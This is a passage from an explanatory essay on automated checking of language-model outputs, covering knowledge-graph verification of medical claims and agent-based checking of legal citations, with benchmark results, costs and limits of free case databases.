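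In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) label a claim unverifiable if the knowledge graph lacks one of its terms, and leave it out of the score. This avoids false alarms, but a false claim about a drug too new to be in the graph also goes unscored. For other claims, their software finds the shortest chain of links between the two terms and scores how well the chain fits the claim. The scores correlated fairly well (0.70) with ratings by 20 British clinicians, but the comparison covered answers to only 16 questions.

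Ji and colleagues use the graph only when it strongly disagrees with a confident text check. In their example, an answer states that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages do not mention Reye's syndrome, so the text checker gives the claim a 93% chance of being supported. The graph gives it 5%. The software combines the two as log-odds, with about three quarters of the weight on the graph, and rejects the claim at 18%. If the graph does not cover the terms, the software relies on the text check alone and can again miss errors that the retrieved passages do not reveal.

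On average, a graph that covered 63% of the pairs of terms in the claims raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 29.2% to 34.2%, while a graph that covered 94% lowered it to 25.2%. But the smaller graph nearly doubled the share for one model's answers and halved it for another's.

The human check is hard to interpret. On claims where the text check and the combined check disagreed, reviewers reportedly sided with the combined check 69.8% of the time and with the text check 63.4% of the time. A reviewer cannot agree with two opposite verdicts, so those shares should not total more than 100%.

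A graph can also cover the terms but leave out the detail needed to catch an error. "Methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis" is true whether a page recommends taking the drug daily or weekly. A check against the graph can catch the wrong schedule only if the graph includes dosing and the software compares it.

For a narrow subject, a developer can put that detail in a knowledge graph and make the model answer from it. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* describes a graph of symptoms, medicines, doses and safety warnings, with links to sources. Unsupported statements appeared in 11 of 78 answers from a model alone and in none of the 78 answers constrained by the graph. With so few answers, the true rate with the graph could still be nearly 4%. Someone also has to build and update a new graph for every subject.

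### Checking legal citations

A legal citation is easier to check than a medical claim in one respect, because it names the document that should support it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a test for citation checkers with 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided, and the researchers checked these in Westlaw.

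The strongest systems are agents that list every citation, quotation and legal claim in the excerpt and mark each as correct, hallucinated or pending. The agent then looks up a case in CourtListener, searches the text of the opinion or searches the web, and updates the list. It repeats this for up to 30 steps. The table shows recall for the five types of error.

| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
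|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The cited page does not support the point | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation is not exact | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

The perfect scores for invented cases are partly due to an easy test. The researchers' invented citations named law report series that do not exist, whereas a chatbot often attaches an invented case to a real series. Stronger models have also come out since these tests.

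The GPT-5 agent's precision of 40.8% means that about six in ten of its flags are false alarms. The proportion would probably be higher in ordinary filings, because errors are likely to be rarer there. In the benchmark, about a quarter of the citations contain a planted or model-made error. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and five are wrong. If each tool wrongly flags the same share of correct citations as in the benchmark, the GPT-5 agent would raise about 42 flags, of which four would be right, and Claude Code would raise about nine, of which three would be right.

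At five minutes per citation, checking every citation by hand would take more than eight hours. Checking only the citations flagged by the GPT-5 agent would take three and a half hours and miss about one error. Checking only those flagged by Claude Code would take about 45 minutes and miss two. A court that wants to catch every invented case should prefer the GPT-5 agent, but Claude Code is more useful to a lawyer who would otherwise check nothing.

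Running the agent also takes many steps. GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps for excerpts with about 3.5 citations, and ran out of steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief collected has more than 1,000 citations, which would take over 4,000 steps at the same rate.

Models do much better when given the right document. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) asked seven models to label 3,396 one-line claims about decisions by New York's highest court. The models had the full text of the relevant decision and labeled each claim as supported, refuted or not found in it. The best model reached 97% accuracy. Missing support was harder for the models to detect than contradiction, and they did worst when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cited. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding and searching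 the cited case.

Both tests check whether the cited case supports the claim, so, like medical claim checking, they miss errors in the source itself. A brief that accurately quoted Judge Neals's flawed opinion would have passed.

### What a free checker cannot read

American judgments are public, but no free service has them all. CourtListener could not find about a tenth of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, and most of the missing ones used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. The federal courts' official system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search.

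A checker that cannot access a case may treat it as invented. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener search did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the 132 by searching elsewhere. A litigant who deleted every flagged citation would lose good authorities, especially obscure ones.

Wrong page numbers are hard to detect for the same reason, since official page numbers come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved lacked usable text or page numbers. In a blog post about the benchmark, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give GPT-5's recall on wrong pages as only 18.2%, so the 52.8% in the paper may not be stable. CourtListener also does not show whether a later court has overruled a case, so a free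 checker could approve a genuine citation to law that no longer applies.

Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly all court decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal therefore expected even a litigant without a lawyer to verify a case with "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated agents, so a person has to do the search.

### What people catch

Courts hold whoever files a document responsible for verifying it. Liu and colleagues describe judges imposing harsher sanctions because milder ones had not worked. Some courts also require filers to disclose that they used AI. Disclosure helps judges identify which filings need a closer look, but it does not show that anyone checked the citations. Lawyers who cited invented cases have often blamed a lack of time. If the filer does not check the citations, the opposing side, clerks and judges have to.

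Liu and colleagues suggest that courts automatically screen filings when they arrive, and that court guides for people without lawyers explain hallucinations and how to check for them. A guide that New Jersey issued in December 2024 mentions neither AI nor invented citations. Courts could sensibly start by screening only for nonexistent cases, since agents are best at finding those, but a clerk should confirm each flag before anyone is penalized.

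Careful people miss small errors even without AI. When the GPT-5 agent flagged passages that the researchers had not altered, some of the flags were correct. The lawyers who wrote the briefs had misspelled case names, cited volume 216 instead of 276, or quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the court had written "jurisdiction of all". The researchers list 17 such errors in briefs to federal appeals courts, all written before chatbots were in wide use.

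People and software tend to miss different things. A human reader would immediately find the restated false answers that misled GPT-3.5 in the 2023 experiment odd. A tired lawyer may overlook a wrong digit that software finds with one search. Both could miss a plausible false rule in a well-written opinion.

Clinicians who sign an AI scribe's note can check it against their memory of the consultation, though those in the Californian pilot changed little in the drafts. A doctor who asks a system for the dose of an unfamiliar drug is less able to spot an error, because a plausible wrong dose gives no reason for suspicion.

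Asking that doctor to approve the whole answer may add little. In a pilot by Ji and colleagues, reviewers often disagreed about the overall correctness of long medical answers. It would be more useful to ask the doctor to open the source for the dose and compare the dose given there with the official drug information. That takes a minute or two and, unlike a support check, can show that the source itself is wrong.
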